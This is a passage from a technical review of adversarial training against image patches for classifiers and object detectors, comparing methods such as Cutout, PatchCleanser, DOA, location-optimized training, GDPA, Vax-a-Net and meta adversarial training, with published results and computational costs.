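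Gains of this kind may not even carry over to other images. In the same test, accuracy was 24.4% with Mixup, a related method that blends two whole images and their labels. On one dataset in *AGVBench* (2026), a benchmark for identifying people from images of their veins, Mixup instead lowered accuracy from 40.93% to 18.80% under FGSM and from 30.45% to 4.87% under PGD.

Recent tests on detectors have used actual patches. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, trained the detector YOLOv5 on COCO with and without extra augmentation meant to make it robust to common occlusions, including geometric changes and replacing parts of the image with Gaussian noise. They then optimized 25 patches against each version. On average, the patches made the ordinary detector miss 60.0% of the objects and the augmented one 59.3%.

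Their patches covered 25% to 30% of the image, and covering that much does harm by itself. In another of their tests, the ordinary detector missed 52.5% of the objects with random noise and 62.1% with optimized patches. Both figures include objects the detector would have missed without any patch, since its recall on clean images was only about 60%.

Lee and colleagues also trained a detector on a set of ready-made patches. It missed only 17.8% of the objects under random noise, but 58.8% when they optimized new patches against it, nearly as many as the ordinary detector missed. A developer who tested this model only with noise would have thought it well protected. The 17.8% is itself doubtful, because average precision was about 0.75 on the images with noise, compared with 0.468 on clean ones. Covering parts of an image should not make detection easier, so the test with noise may have reused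 images from training. The result with new patches does not have this problem.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tried random blocks on a detector that finds cars in aerial video, where an attacker wants to hide a car by putting a patch on its roof. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 on 780 images from one camera, tested it on 63 more, and measured its average confidence in the cars actually present. At the usual threshold, the detector reports a car only if its confidence is at least 0.5.

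In training, they pasted a patch of random pixels onto the middle of every car and generated new pixels on each pass through the data. Under a universal patch optimized against the finished detector, this training raised the average confidence from 0.14 to 0.25, so most cars probably remained hidden at the usual threshold. AP fell from 0.95 to 0.92. It was high in both cases because the detector still ranked the cars above nearly everything else in the scene, though with little confidence. An operator at this site could find most of the cars by lowering the threshold, whether or not the detector had been trained with random patches.

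Confidence rose to 0.62 when Wang and colleagues also painted everything outside the cars' boxes black during part of the training. Most of ARMOR's protection therefore seems to come from removing the background, which is nearly the reverse of Cutout. The figure also depends on the attack's starting point, because confidence fell to 0.48 when Wang and colleagues started from random values instead of the original attack's patch, which was made for the undefended detector.

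### Where random occlusion is useful

Training with random occlusion helps networks recognize partly hidden objects, as it was designed to. Yun and colleagues covered ImageNet photographs with black squares of increasing size, and both Cutout and CutMix made the network clearly more accurate on them. CutMix did almost as well as Cutout, although its training images contained no blank areas. In *AGVBench*, too, accuracy stayed stable under Cutout and CutMix with up to half of a vein image masked, while it fell quickly under methods that don't cut out regions. Such training is useful when a camera's images often show people behind cars or signs behind branches.

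Random occlusion may also be the only practical option when labeled images are scarce. Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training on their few hundred aerial images too, and report, without giving figures, that it was highly unstable and gave bad results in every test.

Random occlusion can also help with actual patches if another part of the system covers the patch first. PatchCleanser, a defence for classifiers, covers the patch without having to locate it. Its masks are chosen so that at least one completely covers any patch up to a given size. For a square patch covering 3% of a 224×224 image, nine masks of 100×100 pixels are enough. PatchCleanser classifies one copy of the image under each mask and, if the labels differ, adds a second mask to the copies in the minority. If the classifier gives the right label under every combination of two masks, no patch of that size can change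 the final answer.

The guarantee is possible because a mask over the patch turns false evidence into missing evidence, which random occlusion does teach a network to handle. Because the network has to recognize objects behind two masks that each hide a fifth of the image, PatchCleanser trains it with Cutout, using two random squares per image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the defence to classifiers that give an image several labels, and also examines training with masks.

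Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, improved on random squares by searching for the most harmful masks. Their method, Greedy Cutout, tries each of the nine masks on a training image and keeps the one with the highest loss. It then adds each of the other eight in turn and keeps the pair with the highest loss. This takes 17 runs of the network, whereas checking every distinct pair would take 45. With the nine masks and a vision transformer on ImageNet, the share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer rose from 52.5% to 57.7%.

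DeVries and Taylor had also begun with targeted masks, which hid the features that activated the network most strongly, and found that random ones worked just as well. But they were measuring accuracy on clean images, which depends on the average case. A guarantee has to hold for the worst pair of masks, and Greedy Cutout's search helped with that. Greedy Cutout is in effect a small version of adversarial training in which the attacker chooses only the positions of blank squares. The trained network still has no guarantee against a patch unless PatchCleanser's masks are applied at test time.

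## Training an image classifier on optimized patches

Blank and random blocks hide part of an object but add no real evidence for a wrong answer. To train a network on such evidence, a developer has to fill the block with colours optimized against that network and decide where in the image to put it. Wu and colleagues published one procedure for this in 2019, and Rao and colleagues published another in 2020. Both procedures make a new, untargeted patch for every training image they attack, and they differ mainly in how they choose its position.

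### Choosing the position with a grey rectangle

Wu and colleagues wanted to train on a single attack that could represent glasses, stickers and other objects an attacker might use. These objects differ in shape, but they all cover a small part of the image, since covering most of it would look suspicious. In their rectangular occlusion attack (ROA), the attacker can place a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with any colours. They call adversarial training with this attack Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA).

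The most thorough search would run PGD at every position and keep the patch with the highest loss. Wu and colleagues considered this too slow, so they choose the position first and the colours afterwards:

1. Put a plain mid-grey rectangle on the image, run the network and note the loss.
2. Move the rectangle by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until it has covered the whole image.
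3. Go back to the position with the highest loss and run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle.
4. Train the network on the resulting image with its correct label.

A 70×70 rectangle fits into the 224×224-pixel face images at 155×155 = 24,025 positions. Wu and colleagues used a stride of five pixels, which leaves 31×31 = 961. On 32×32 traffic signs they used a 7×7 rectangle and a stride of two, which leaves 169 of 676 positions. Testing each position takes one forward pass, a run of the network without backpropagation. The PGD that follows takes at most 50 forward and 50 backward passes, so on faces, choosing the position takes most of the computation. Running 50 PGD steps at all 961 positions would take 48,050 passes in each direction.

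To save time, they also tried a shortlist. They compute the gradient of the loss for the unpatched image once, and give each possible rectangle $R$ the score

$$s(R)=\sum_{i\in R} g_i^2$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for value $i$. They then try the grey rectangle only at the positions with the highest scores, 30 for faces and 10 for signs. On faces this replaces 961 forward passes with 30, plus one forward and one backward pass for the gradient. The score is only a rough guide, because a gradient describes small changes and a grey rectangle is a large one. The shortlist may also crowd into one part of the image, since two 70×70 rectangles five pixels apart share 93% of their area.

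Training with the shortlist was nearly as effective as training with the full search. Wu and colleagues tested the trained networks with universal patches about the same size as the training rectangles. With patches covering 10% of a face, accuracy was 97.29% after training with the full search, 96.31% with the shortlist, and 41.21% for the undefended network. With patches covering 5% of a traffic sign, accuracy was 89.02% with the full search, 90.68% with the shortlist, and 75.87% for the undefended network. The full search worked better against eyeglass frames and stop-sign stickers.

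PGD may change each value inside the rectangle by up to 127.5 on a 0–255 scale, which is enough to reach any colour from mid-grey. Wu and colleagues tried 7, 20, 30 and 50 steps, with step sizes of 32, 16, 8 and 4 respectively. Each combination can move a value by at least 200 in total, so even the shortest attack can turn grey into black or white, and the advantage of the longer attacks is their finer steps.

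DOA training on faces runs for only five epochs (passes through the training set). With 3,178 images, that makes 15,890 patches. Placing them takes about 15 million forward passes with the full search and about half a million with the shortlist.

### Moving the patch while optimizing it

Rao and colleagues search for the position and the colours together. Each training patch starts with random colours at a random permitted position and then goes through 25 iterations:

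1. Paste the patch into the image, run the network and record the loss.
2. Change the colours by one PGD step.
3. Shift the recoloured patch two pixels up and run the network again. Do the same for down, left and right.
4. If any of the shifted patches has a higher loss than the one recorded at the start, move the patch to the best of them. Otherwise leave it where it is.

The attack returns the patch from the iteration with the highest loss. Trying all four directions takes five forward passes per iteration instead of one. A faster variant tries only one direction, chosen at random each time, and takes two passes.

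The published algorithm has a small bias towards moving the patch. It compares the loss for the shifted patches, which already have the new colours, with the loss for the old colours at the old position. It can therefore move the patch away from a position where the new colours would have been more effective. Checking for this would take one more forward pass per iteration. The bias probably matters little, because the attack keeps the best patch it has found.

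A more serious limit is that the search only checks positions two pixels away. Over 25 iterations a patch could travel 50 pixels, more than the width of the image, but it stops moving if all four neighbouring positions look worse, even when a position on the other side of the image is much better. Random starting positions partly make up for this, since the same image comes up many times during training and the attack starts somewhere else each time.

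### The protected centre and the training batches

If the patch cannot overlap the central 10×10 pixels, it must fit within a border 11 pixels wide on every side, which leaves 336 of the 625 possible positions.

Rao and colleagues keep patches out of the centre of the image because adversarial training assumes that the correct label still applies after patching. If a patch hides the number on a speed-limit sign, nobody can tell which limit it shows, so training the network to give the original label teaches it to guess. When they allowed patches in the centre, they observed a significant drop in accuracy from occlusion, for instance in the network trained on random blocks.

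DOA has no such restriction. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a 7×7 rectangle makes the network classify a 45 mph sign as a 30 mph sign. In their face examples, the rectangles cover the eyes or the upper lip, and they say this also makes the faces harder for people to recognize.

Protecting the centre of the image means that the network never trains on a patch there. Rao and colleagues' attacks also avoid the centre, so their results don't show how well the network would cope with an attacker who sticks a patch on the centre of a sign.

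Rao and colleagues train a ResNet-20 from scratch for 200 epochs with stochastic gradient descent. The learning rate starts at 0.075 and shrinks by 5% after each epoch. Each batch has 50 clean images and 50 patched ones, and each patched image gets a single attack of 25 iterations. Leaving half the batch clean halves the number of attacks to compute. Both halves get the usual random crops and contrast normalization. Some of the CIFAR10 images are also mirrored, but none of the signs are.

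### Results on CIFAR10 and traffic signs

The table gives the error in percent for Rao and colleagues' networks. Each attack again had 33 attempts per image. The attack with an optimized position is the four-direction search.

| Training | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, random places | CIFAR10, optimized position | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, random places | GTSRB, optimized position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
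| Normal | 9.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.7 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| Patches at random places | 9.1 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 2.1 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| One-direction search | 8.7 | 54.2 | 62.8 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Four-direction search | 8.8 | 39.6 | 45.1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 10.6 |

Patch training cut the failure rate on traffic signs from nearly 100% to about 10%. On CIFAR10, it cut the rate from 100% to 45.1% for the best network, but that network is still far from safe.

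On signs, searching for patch positions with either method lowered the error by about six percentage points compared with random placement, and the two searches differed by two or three images. On CIFAR10, the one-direction search made almost no difference under the strongest attack, while the four-direction search lowered the error by 18.2 points. Rao and colleagues trained one network per variant, so it is unclear how much these figures would vary between training runs.

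The 18.2-point difference is surprisingly large. When the attacker also searched for positions, the error of the network trained on random placements rose by only 2.4 points, from 60.9% to 63.3%. If untrained positions had been its main weakness, the error should have risen much more. The four-direction network was also much better against patches at random positions. Searching during training more likely helps because it strengthens the training attack in general, giving each iteration four more chances to raise the loss. The four-direction search also uses five times as many forward passes, and its lead on CIFAR10 disappeared when Rao and colleagues gave every variant the same number of passes.

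To see which positions were still vulnerable, they ran the attack from 1,000 starting points on individual images. A patch could fool the networks trained normally or with random blocks from nearly anywhere in the border, but it had to move to a few specific places to fool the patch-trained networks. In the example they show, none of the 1,000 attempts fooled the network trained with the four-direction search.

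Universal patches fooled the four-direction network much less often than image-specific ones. Rao and colleagues optimized universal patches towards one of the ten CIFAR10 classes. The robust test error was 74.8% for the normally trained network and 9.1% for the four-direction network, close to the latter's clean error of 8.8%. A printed patch that has to work on many objects is closer to this test than to the image-specific attack, although each image was tested against a patch with only one target class.

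Patch training did far better on both datasets than an existing defence that filters the image with a sparse Fourier transform before classification. Under the same attack, the better of that defence's two versions had an error of 90.6% on CIFAR10 and 79.6% on signs.

### Position first, or position and colours together

DOA uses a grey rectangle to choose the patch's position before it optimizes the colours, and the best position for a grey rectangle may not be the best one for an optimized patch. Suppose a grey rectangle raises the loss to 1.2 when placed on a cat's face and to 0.3 when placed on the carpet beside it. After PGD, the patch on the face might reach a loss of 4 and the one on the carpet 6, since an optimized patch can raise the loss without covering any of the cat. DOA would still train on the patch on the face, because the grey rectangle gave a higher loss there.

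Rao and colleagues' search avoids this mistake because it tests each position with the patch's current colours. But it only tests neighbouring positions, whereas DOA searches the whole image. Rao and colleagues call DOA the work closest to theirs but did not train a DOA network for comparison, so it is unclear which limit matters more.

Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, made the same objection to DOA and tested an alternative, GDPA. They trained a second network, a generator, to take an image and output the colours and coordinates of a patch. Whole-pixel coordinates provide no gradient, so Li and Ji used interpolation to allow fractional ones. A patch shifted by 2.3 pixels becomes a weighted mixture of the patch shifted by two pixels and by three, which makes the loss change smoothly with the coordinates and lets backpropagation adjust them.

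On undefended face networks, the joint search helped most with small patches. With patches covering 2% of the image, GDPA succeeded on 76.4% of the faces and ROA with the full search on 64.5%. When Li and Ji gave GDPA random positions instead of learned ones, its success rate fell to 58.8%, so most of its advantage came from the learned positions. With patches covering 10% of the image, both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of the faces, because a patch of that size works in so many places that optimizing its position adds little.

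These comparisons favour GDPA to some extent. Li and Ji designed GDPA and ran the tests of both methods. They gave ROA 50 steps per image, but trained GDPA's generator for 30 epochs before using it to attack.

### Larger images

CIFAR10 has ten classes and images 32 pixels wide, and Wu and colleagues' face network had to distinguish only ten people. Two groups have tried patch training on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger photographs.

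In *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020) further trained three pretrained networks (VGG-19, Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2) on the full set of 1.2 million images. They used a generator to make round patches aimed at ten chosen classes. They pasted the patches at random positions and rotations, with sizes from 1% to 25% of the image, and updated the generator and the classifier in turn. The classifier's loss included both clean and patched images.

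They then attacked the finished networks with Brown and colleagues' method, using the networks' own gradients. With universal patches covering 10% of the image, the three networks classified 41.0%, 51.3% and 60.7% of the test images correctly, up from 4.1%, 6.8% and 9.3% before the extra training. With patches covering 25%, they classified 14.7%, 23.5% and 35.0% correctly.

The defence was better at blocking the attacker's chosen label than at restoring the right one. Under the 10% patches, VGG-19 gave the chosen label for 5.3% of the images, down from 91.0%. It gave the right label for 41.0% and some other wrong label for more than half. That may be good enough when the danger is impersonation, but not when a car needs to recognize a stop sign.

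The test was also easier for the classifier than Rao and colleagues' test. The attacker had to use one patch for many images, aim it at one of the ten classes that the training patches targeted, and place it at random. An attacker who could optimize a patch for each image and freely choose its position and target class would probably lower these figures considerably.

Li and Ji trained a VGG-19 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class, using patches of 70×70 pixels. They tested it on the 50,000 validation images with LaVAN, an earlier attack that also optimizes visible patches. The figures below are accuracy in percent, and patch sizes are shares of the image.

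| Training | Clean | 1% patch | 2% patch | 5% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| $L_\infty$ | 62.4 | 45.4 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| DOA with shortlist | 61.9 | 52.8 | 51.1 | 47.3 |
| DOA with full search | 62.0 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 50.6 |
| GDPA | 62.2 | 58.3 | 56.9 | 53.2 |

Both forms of patch training beat $L_\infty$ training by 35 to 41 points against the 5% patch. Training on GDPA's patches beat DOA with the full search by only 2.6 to 4.1 points, and the full search beat the shortlist by only 1.4 to 3.3. At least against this attack, optimizing the patch at all seems to matter more than perfecting its position.

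These two seem to be the most recent published examples of patch training on an ImageNet classifier, though a newer, less visible one may exist. Later work on large classifiers has used other methods. Saha and colleagues search for harmful blank masks, which resembles DOA without the PGD. To reduce the computation for a set of 36 smaller masks, they first try the nine large masks and then only the four small ones that cover the most harmful large one. Choosing two masks this way takes about 25 forward passes instead of 666. With the smaller masks, their training raised the share of ImageNet images with a guaranteed correct answer from 58.1% to 62.3%. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) defends vision transformers by applying randomized transformations to their tokens, the vectors that represent the small squares of an image.

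The ImageNet evidence for patch training comes from architectures that predate vision transformers, and neither research group tested them with an attack as demanding as the 33 attempts per image used on CIFAR10.

### Whether patch training costs clean accuracy

Unlike ordinary adversarial training, patch training did not make Rao and colleagues' networks less accurate on clean images. Clean error on CIFAR10 fell from 9.7% to 8.8% with the four-direction search, and on traffic signs it stayed at 2.7%. They did not test why, but they expect that patched images differ so much from clean ones that learning to classify them does not interfere with classifying clean images. They add that the patches may even act as a regularizer, which keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely.

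Sharma and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference between patched and original images. In their survey, they write that training on images so unlike the originals will shift the network's decisions and reduce its accuracy. They also call conventional adversarial training infeasible for patches because a patch can appear in so many positions and each iteration needs new patches. However, they report that Rao and colleagues adversarially trained against patches without losing accuracy.

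The part about regularization has some support. On CIFAR10, random blocks with no adversarial content brought two thirds of the improvement. On signs, random blocks had the lowest clean error, 2.0%. The error rose to 2.1% with optimized patches at random places, 2.4% with the one-direction search and 2.7% with the four-direction search. This could mean that training on stronger attacks slightly lowers accuracy and the benefit of the blocks offsets the loss. But the difference between 2.0% and 2.7% is about nine of the 1,273 test signs, so it could also be chance.

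Distance alone can't explain this, because DOA's patches are just as far from clean images and its results are mixed. On faces, clean accuracy hardly changed, from 99.30% to between 98.83% and 99.53%. On Wu and colleagues' traffic signs, it fell from 98.69% to between 92.51% and 97.53%, depending on the rectangle, the number of PGD steps and the search. In all eight pairs of sign networks that differed only in the search, the full search gave lower clean accuracy than the shortlist.

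One possible reason is that the full search more often finds the position where a grey rectangle hides the symbol, so the network trains on more unreadable signs. Rao and colleagues prevented this by keeping patches out of the centre of the image. Half of each of their training batches was also clean, whereas Wu and colleagues' training objective contains only attacked images. Either difference might explain why Wu and colleagues' sign networks lost accuracy and Rao and colleagues' did not. The amount of data might also explain it, since Wu and colleagues had 3,509 training signs and Rao and colleagues had 35,600.

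The ImageNet results conflict in a similar way. Gittings and colleagues included clean images in the loss and report no drop in clean accuracy for any of their three networks. Inception-ResNet-v2 improved from 78.8% to 80.3%. Li and Ji's networks lost more than 14 points, but the network with $L_\infty$ training lost just as much, which suggests a shared cause, most likely the long retraining on ten images per class. On traffic signs, GDPA training left clean accuracy at 98.5%, compared with 98.7% for ordinary training, although its stated objective has no separate term for clean images. Including clean images may therefore help without being strictly necessary.

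A fairly simple experiment to settle the matter would start from Rao and colleagues' settings, train one model without the clean half of each batch and another with patches allowed in the centre of the image, and compare their error rates on clean images. For now, developers should measure clean accuracy after patch training, which can preserve it but may not always do so.

### Choosing the settings

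The patch size should be based on the largest patch an attacker could plausibly use. Rao and colleagues instead chose 8×8 because the attack on the undefended CIFAR10 network hardly improved beyond that size. This makes the test hard, but the choice is unrelated to what someone might stick on a sign. Their border also limits the useful patch size. An 11×11 patch is as wide as the border and has only 84 permitted positions, which they suggest is why the attack on signs became slightly weaker at that size. If the attacker's patch size is uncertain, varying the size during training, as Gittings and colleagues did, is reasonable.

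A protected region makes sense when a patch could hide the only feature that distinguishes two classes. A fixed central square suits datasets such as GTSRB, where the sign fills the frame. In ordinary photographs the object may be anywhere, so the square might protect only background. A better rule would allow every position that an attacker can reach and where a person could still name the object. On a speed-limit sign, it might allow patches on the rim and on part of a digit but not over the whole number. None of these papers tried such a rule, which would require either object outlines or a manual check of a sample of patched images.

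The number of steps multiplied by the step size must be large enough for a pixel value to reach either end of the colour range. That distance is half the range from a mid-grey start and can be nearly all of it from a random start. Rao and colleagues used 25 iterations in training. Wu and colleagues' results for 7 to 50 steps show no steady gain in robustness to stickers as the number of steps increases, but the test used only 40 stop signs, so a moderate gain could easily have gone unnoticed.

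Position search is worth adding once training with random placement works. It brought a clear gain on traffic signs, where patch position matters a great deal. On CIFAR10, only the four-direction search brought a gain, and it required extra computation. For large images, using DOA's shortlist takes less computation than the full search and performed nearly as well in most tests.

A batch of half clean and half patched images is a reasonable starting point, because it worked for Rao and colleagues and requires running the attack on only half the images. None of these papers compared different proportions. A developer whose network loses accuracy on clean images could raise their proportion, but should then retest the network against patch attacks, since it will have trained on fewer patches.

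## Reducing the cost of making patches during training

Making a patch during training usually takes far more computation than the weight update that follows. This is practical for 32×32 photographs, but detectors work on much larger images, often with several people or cars in each, any of which may carry a patch. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make useful training patches with fewer runs of the network.

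### Counting passes through the network

Li and colleagues compare methods by the number of passes, or runs of the network, that each weight update needs. They assume that each of the $n$ objects in an image gets its own patch, and that the older attacks handle the objects one at a time.

- Location-optimized training, the method of Rao and colleagues, takes $n\times k\times(1+t)$ passes. Here $k$ is the number of colour steps and $t$ is the number of new positions the attack tries after each step.
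- DOA, the method of Wu and colleagues, takes $n\times(t+k)$ passes. It first tries $t$ positions and then runs $k$ PGD steps at the best one.
- Meta adversarial training (MAT), which Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) introduced in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, takes $n\times(p+1)$ passes. It tries $p$ stored patches and then improves the most harmful one.
- PBCAT takes one pass, however many objects there are.

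For a street scene with seven pedestrians, location-optimized training with 25 colour steps and four directions to try after each step needs 7×25×5 = 875 passes. DOA with a shortlist of 30 positions and 30 PGD steps needs 7×60 = 420 passes, and MAT with five stored patches to choose from needs 7×6 = 42.

These counts are rough because they treat a forward pass alone the same as a forward pass followed by a backward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Of the 125 passes per pedestrian in location-optimized training, 100 only test a position and need no gradient. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, the attack takes about 175 units per pedestrian, less than half of the 375 it would take if all 125 passes included a backward pass.

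The count also slightly favours PBCAT, because its single pass also covers the weight update, while the older methods need another pass for that. For MAT, the count includes only one pass for improving the chosen patch, but Metzen and colleagues count $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes for this, one more of each for the weight update, and $F$ forward passes for choosing among $F$ stored patches. With their main settings, $K=F=5$, that makes 11 forward and 6 backward passes per image.

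The older methods don't need the factor $n$ for the colour steps. A backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel in the image, so one pass gives the gradients for all seven patches, and the attack can update them together, as PBCAT does.

Sharing passes in the position search is harder. If all seven patches move at once and the loss rises, the attacker can't tell which moves helped. But a detector's loss is a sum over boxes, so the training program could assign each patch the part of the loss from its own pedestrian, as long as the patches have little effect on neighbouring pedestrians. The attack on the street scene would then need 125 passes instead of 875, or 60 instead of 420 with DOA. Li and colleagues did not try this. They left the older methods out of their experiments because they considered them difficult to adapt to detectors, so their counts describe the adaptation that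 needs the most passes.

The factor also disappears if the attacker has only one patch per image. Metzen and colleagues made that assumption when they trained a traffic-light detector with MAT, although Li and colleagues list MAT among methods designed for classifiers.

### Colour steps or position steps

When the number of forward passes is limited, trying more positions leaves fewer passes for optimizing the colours. With $B$ forward passes and $t$ trial positions after each colour step, the attack can take $B/(1+t)$ colour steps. Rao and colleagues compared their training attacks at 50 forward passes each. The table also shows two of their networks with other budgets. The last two columns give the robust test error in percent under the four-direction attack.

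| Patch position in training | Colour steps | Forward passes | CIFAR10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 25 | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 35.7 | 20.0 |
| One-direction search | 25 | 50 | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Four-direction search | 10 | 50 | 56.5 | 23.2 |
| Four-direction search | 25 | 125 | 45.1 | 10.6 |

On CIFAR10, random placement gave the lowest error for 50 passes, at 35.7%. The four-direction search had an error about 21 points higher with the same number of passes, and still had an error of 45.1% with 125. Doubling the colour steps at random positions from 25 to 50 lowered the error by 27.6 points, more than any change to the position search did.

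On traffic signs, where position matters more, the one-direction search had the lowest error, at 10.4% compared with 20.0% for random placement. The four-direction search did worst of the three at 50 passes. Its more thorough search left only ten colour steps, and it allowed fewer moves, so a patch could travel at most 20 pixels instead of 50.

The comparison counts only forward passes, so it is less equal than it looks. Each colour step also needs a backward pass, so random placement used 50 backward passes, the one-direction search 25 and the four-direction search 10. If a backward pass again counts as two units, the three attacks used 150, 100 and 70 units. With 150 units, the four-direction search could have taken 21 colour steps instead of 10, and its error on CIFAR10 would probably have been close to the 45.1% it reached with 25. Random placement would still have done better on CIFAR10,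 though by less. Its advantage over the network trained with 125 passes also holds on this estimate, because that attack used 175 units to random placement's 150.

On signs, going from 25 to 50 colour steps at random positions raised the error from 16.4% to 20.0%, a difference of about 46 of the 1,273 test signs. This is odd, because stronger attacks in training should not make a network weaker. With only one network trained per setting, the increase may be variation between training runs. If so, differences of three or four points elsewhere in the table mean little. The gaps of 10 to 27 points are harder to explain by variation between runs.

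A developer can find out with little computation which kind of step to add by attacking the undefended model with patches at one fixed place, then with patches at random places. If both attacks succeed on nearly every image, as on CIFAR10, additional colour steps will probably help more. If the success rate depends strongly on the place, as on the signs, some position search is worthwhile. Rao and colleagues point out that their search is greedy and expect more efficient searches to do better with the same computation.

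### Keeping a collection of patches

All these attacks start from scratch on every image and throw the finished patch away. This is especially wasteful for universal patches, which have to raise the average loss over all images:

$$\rho(\theta)=\max_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y,r}\left[L\big(\theta,\,F(x,\xi,r),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\xi$ is the patch, and $F$ pastes the patch into image $x$ at a random position $r$. An exact method would have to optimize a new patch over the whole training set after every batch.

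Since one batch changes the weights only slightly, a patch that was harmful before the update is usually a good starting point after it. An earlier method, universal adversarial training (UAT), keeps a single patch and improves it by one gradient step per batch. MAT keeps a large collection instead. Each stored patch has its own target class and step size, which stay fixed. For each training image, the program does the following:

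1. Draw $F$ patches at random from the collection, paste each into the image at a random position, run the network, and keep the one with the highest loss.
2. Improve that patch with $K$ gradient steps on this image, pushing the network towards the patch's target class.
3. Update the network's weights on the patched image with its correct label.
4. Move the stored patch part of the way towards the improved one.

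With $\Xi$ for the stored patch and $\xi$ for the improved one, the last step is

$$\Xi\leftarrow(1-\sigma)\,\Xi+\sigma\,\xi$$

Metzen and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.25, so the stored patch moves a quarter of the way towards the improved patch. If a stored colour value is 0.40 and the improved patch has 0.80 in the same place, the new stored value is 0.50. The improved patch fits one image, so moving only part of the way lets the stored patch average over many images. The rule comes from Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm, which means that it learns a starting point from which a few steps are enough for each new task.

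The method also keeps the patches different from one another. The target classes rotate through all the classes in the dataset. The step sizes are random values between 0.0001 and 0.1, so some patches change quickly and others slowly. Each patch starts as a shrunken training photograph of its target class rather than as random noise.

The main test used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, with patches of 24×24 pixels, about 14% of the image. The collection had 1,000 patches, so over 75 epochs of 100,000 training images, the program used each one about 7,500 times on average. A patch could therefore receive thousands of gradient steps during training, although each image added only five.

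The table shows percent accuracy under universal patches optimized for 2,500 steps, averaged over five training runs. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of four attacks. Two of these appear in the table, one starting from random pixels and the other from a training photograph. The other two restrict the patch to smooth patterns or reuse patches from earlier in training.

| Training | Clean | Random start | Photograph start | Worst of four |
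|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| New patch for each image | 57 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| UAT | 49 | 41 | 9 | 9 |
| MAT | 59 | 56 | 55 | 53 |
| MAT with one gradient step | 58 | 55 | 53 | 45 |
| MAT started from random pixels | 58 | 56 | 32 | 23 |

MAT was nearly as accurate under the worst attack as the ordinary network was on clean images, and it had the highest clean accuracy in the comparison. Under an attack that uses no gradients, MAT's accuracy was 56.9% and UAT's was 26.7%, so hidden gradients probably don't explain MAT's robustness.

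In the ablations, cutting the gradient steps from five to one lowered the worst accuracy by 8 points, while starting the collection from random pixels lowered it by 30. This suggests that when a good stored patch is available, a long attack on each image matters less than having the right kinds of patches in the collection. In contrast, Rao and colleagues found that extra colour steps made a large difference on CIFAR10, but every patch in their experiments began as noise.

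Starting patches from random pixels also carries a risk that some attacks don't expose. The two MAT networks with five gradient steps both reached 56% under an attack that itself started from random pixels, and the gap between them appeared only under the other attacks. UAT looked partly successful for the same reason.

The row for new patches is weaker evidence about ordinary patch training than it seems, because that baseline used only five steps per patch, with the same random step sizes as MAT. The typical step size in that range is about 0.003, so five steps would move a colour by only about 0.016. MAT can save these small changes and add to them later, but the baseline started again each time and so trained mostly on random noise. Rao and colleagues' 25-step attacks would have been a fairer comparison.

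Training MAT took about two days on one NVIDIA V100 graphics card, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training. MAT took only about an hour longer than the baseline that makes new patches, even though MAT's patches were stronger.

Metzen and colleagues also trained a YOLOv3 detector on photographs of traffic lights. The patches covered 0.45% of the image and did not touch any light. They used a smaller version of MAT, with ten stored patches, three gradient steps and no selection among candidates. On clean images, mean average precision (mAP), the average of AP over the classes, was 0.41 for every training method. Under attack, mAP fell to 0.09 with ordinary training and 0.26 with UAT. With MAT, it fell to 0.35 when the stored patches started as random pixels and 0.38 when they started as crops of training photographs.

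The patch harmed the undefended detector mostly by causing false detections of traffic lights on or near the patch, and less by making it miss real lights. Its recall fell only from 0.47 to 0.37. UAT preserved recall slightly better than MAT, whose advantage here was mainly in preventing false detections.

These results are the best evidence so far that patch training can work with a moderate amount of computation, but they cover only universal patches. A patch optimized for a single image only has to work on that image, so it would probably do more harm. The stored patches are also all one size (24×24 pixels in the classifier tests), so a developer who expects patches of several sizes would need several collections or a way to rescale the stored patches.

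### Training a patch generator

A second network can make the patches. In Vax-a-Net, Gittings and colleagues use a generator that takes a list of random numbers and a target class and outputs a 64×64 patch. New random numbers give a new patch. Optimizing one universal patch with Brown and colleagues' method takes several minutes, while the generator makes a patch in less than a second.

Training has two phases. In the first, the classifier stays frozen while the generator learns to fool it. By the end of this phase, the generator's patches produced the target label about 80% of the time. In the second phase, the program updates the two networks in turn, batch by batch. The generator's learning rate is 0.001 and the classifier's is 0.0000002, so the classifier changes only a little at each update.

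The classifier's loss has three parts:

$$L_f=J\big(f(\hat x),y\big)+J\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,J\big(f(w),c\big)$$

$J$ is the usual classification loss, $\hat x$ is the patched image, $x$ is the clean one and $w$ is an ordinary photograph of the target class $c$. The third term keeps the classifier from resisting every toaster patch by never predicting "toaster", which would make it fail on real toasters. Gittings and colleagues gave this term a weight $\lambda$ of 2. VGG-19's accuracy on clean photographs of the ten target classes even rose, from 61.6% to 90.8%, apparently because the extra training made the network much more likely to predict those classes.

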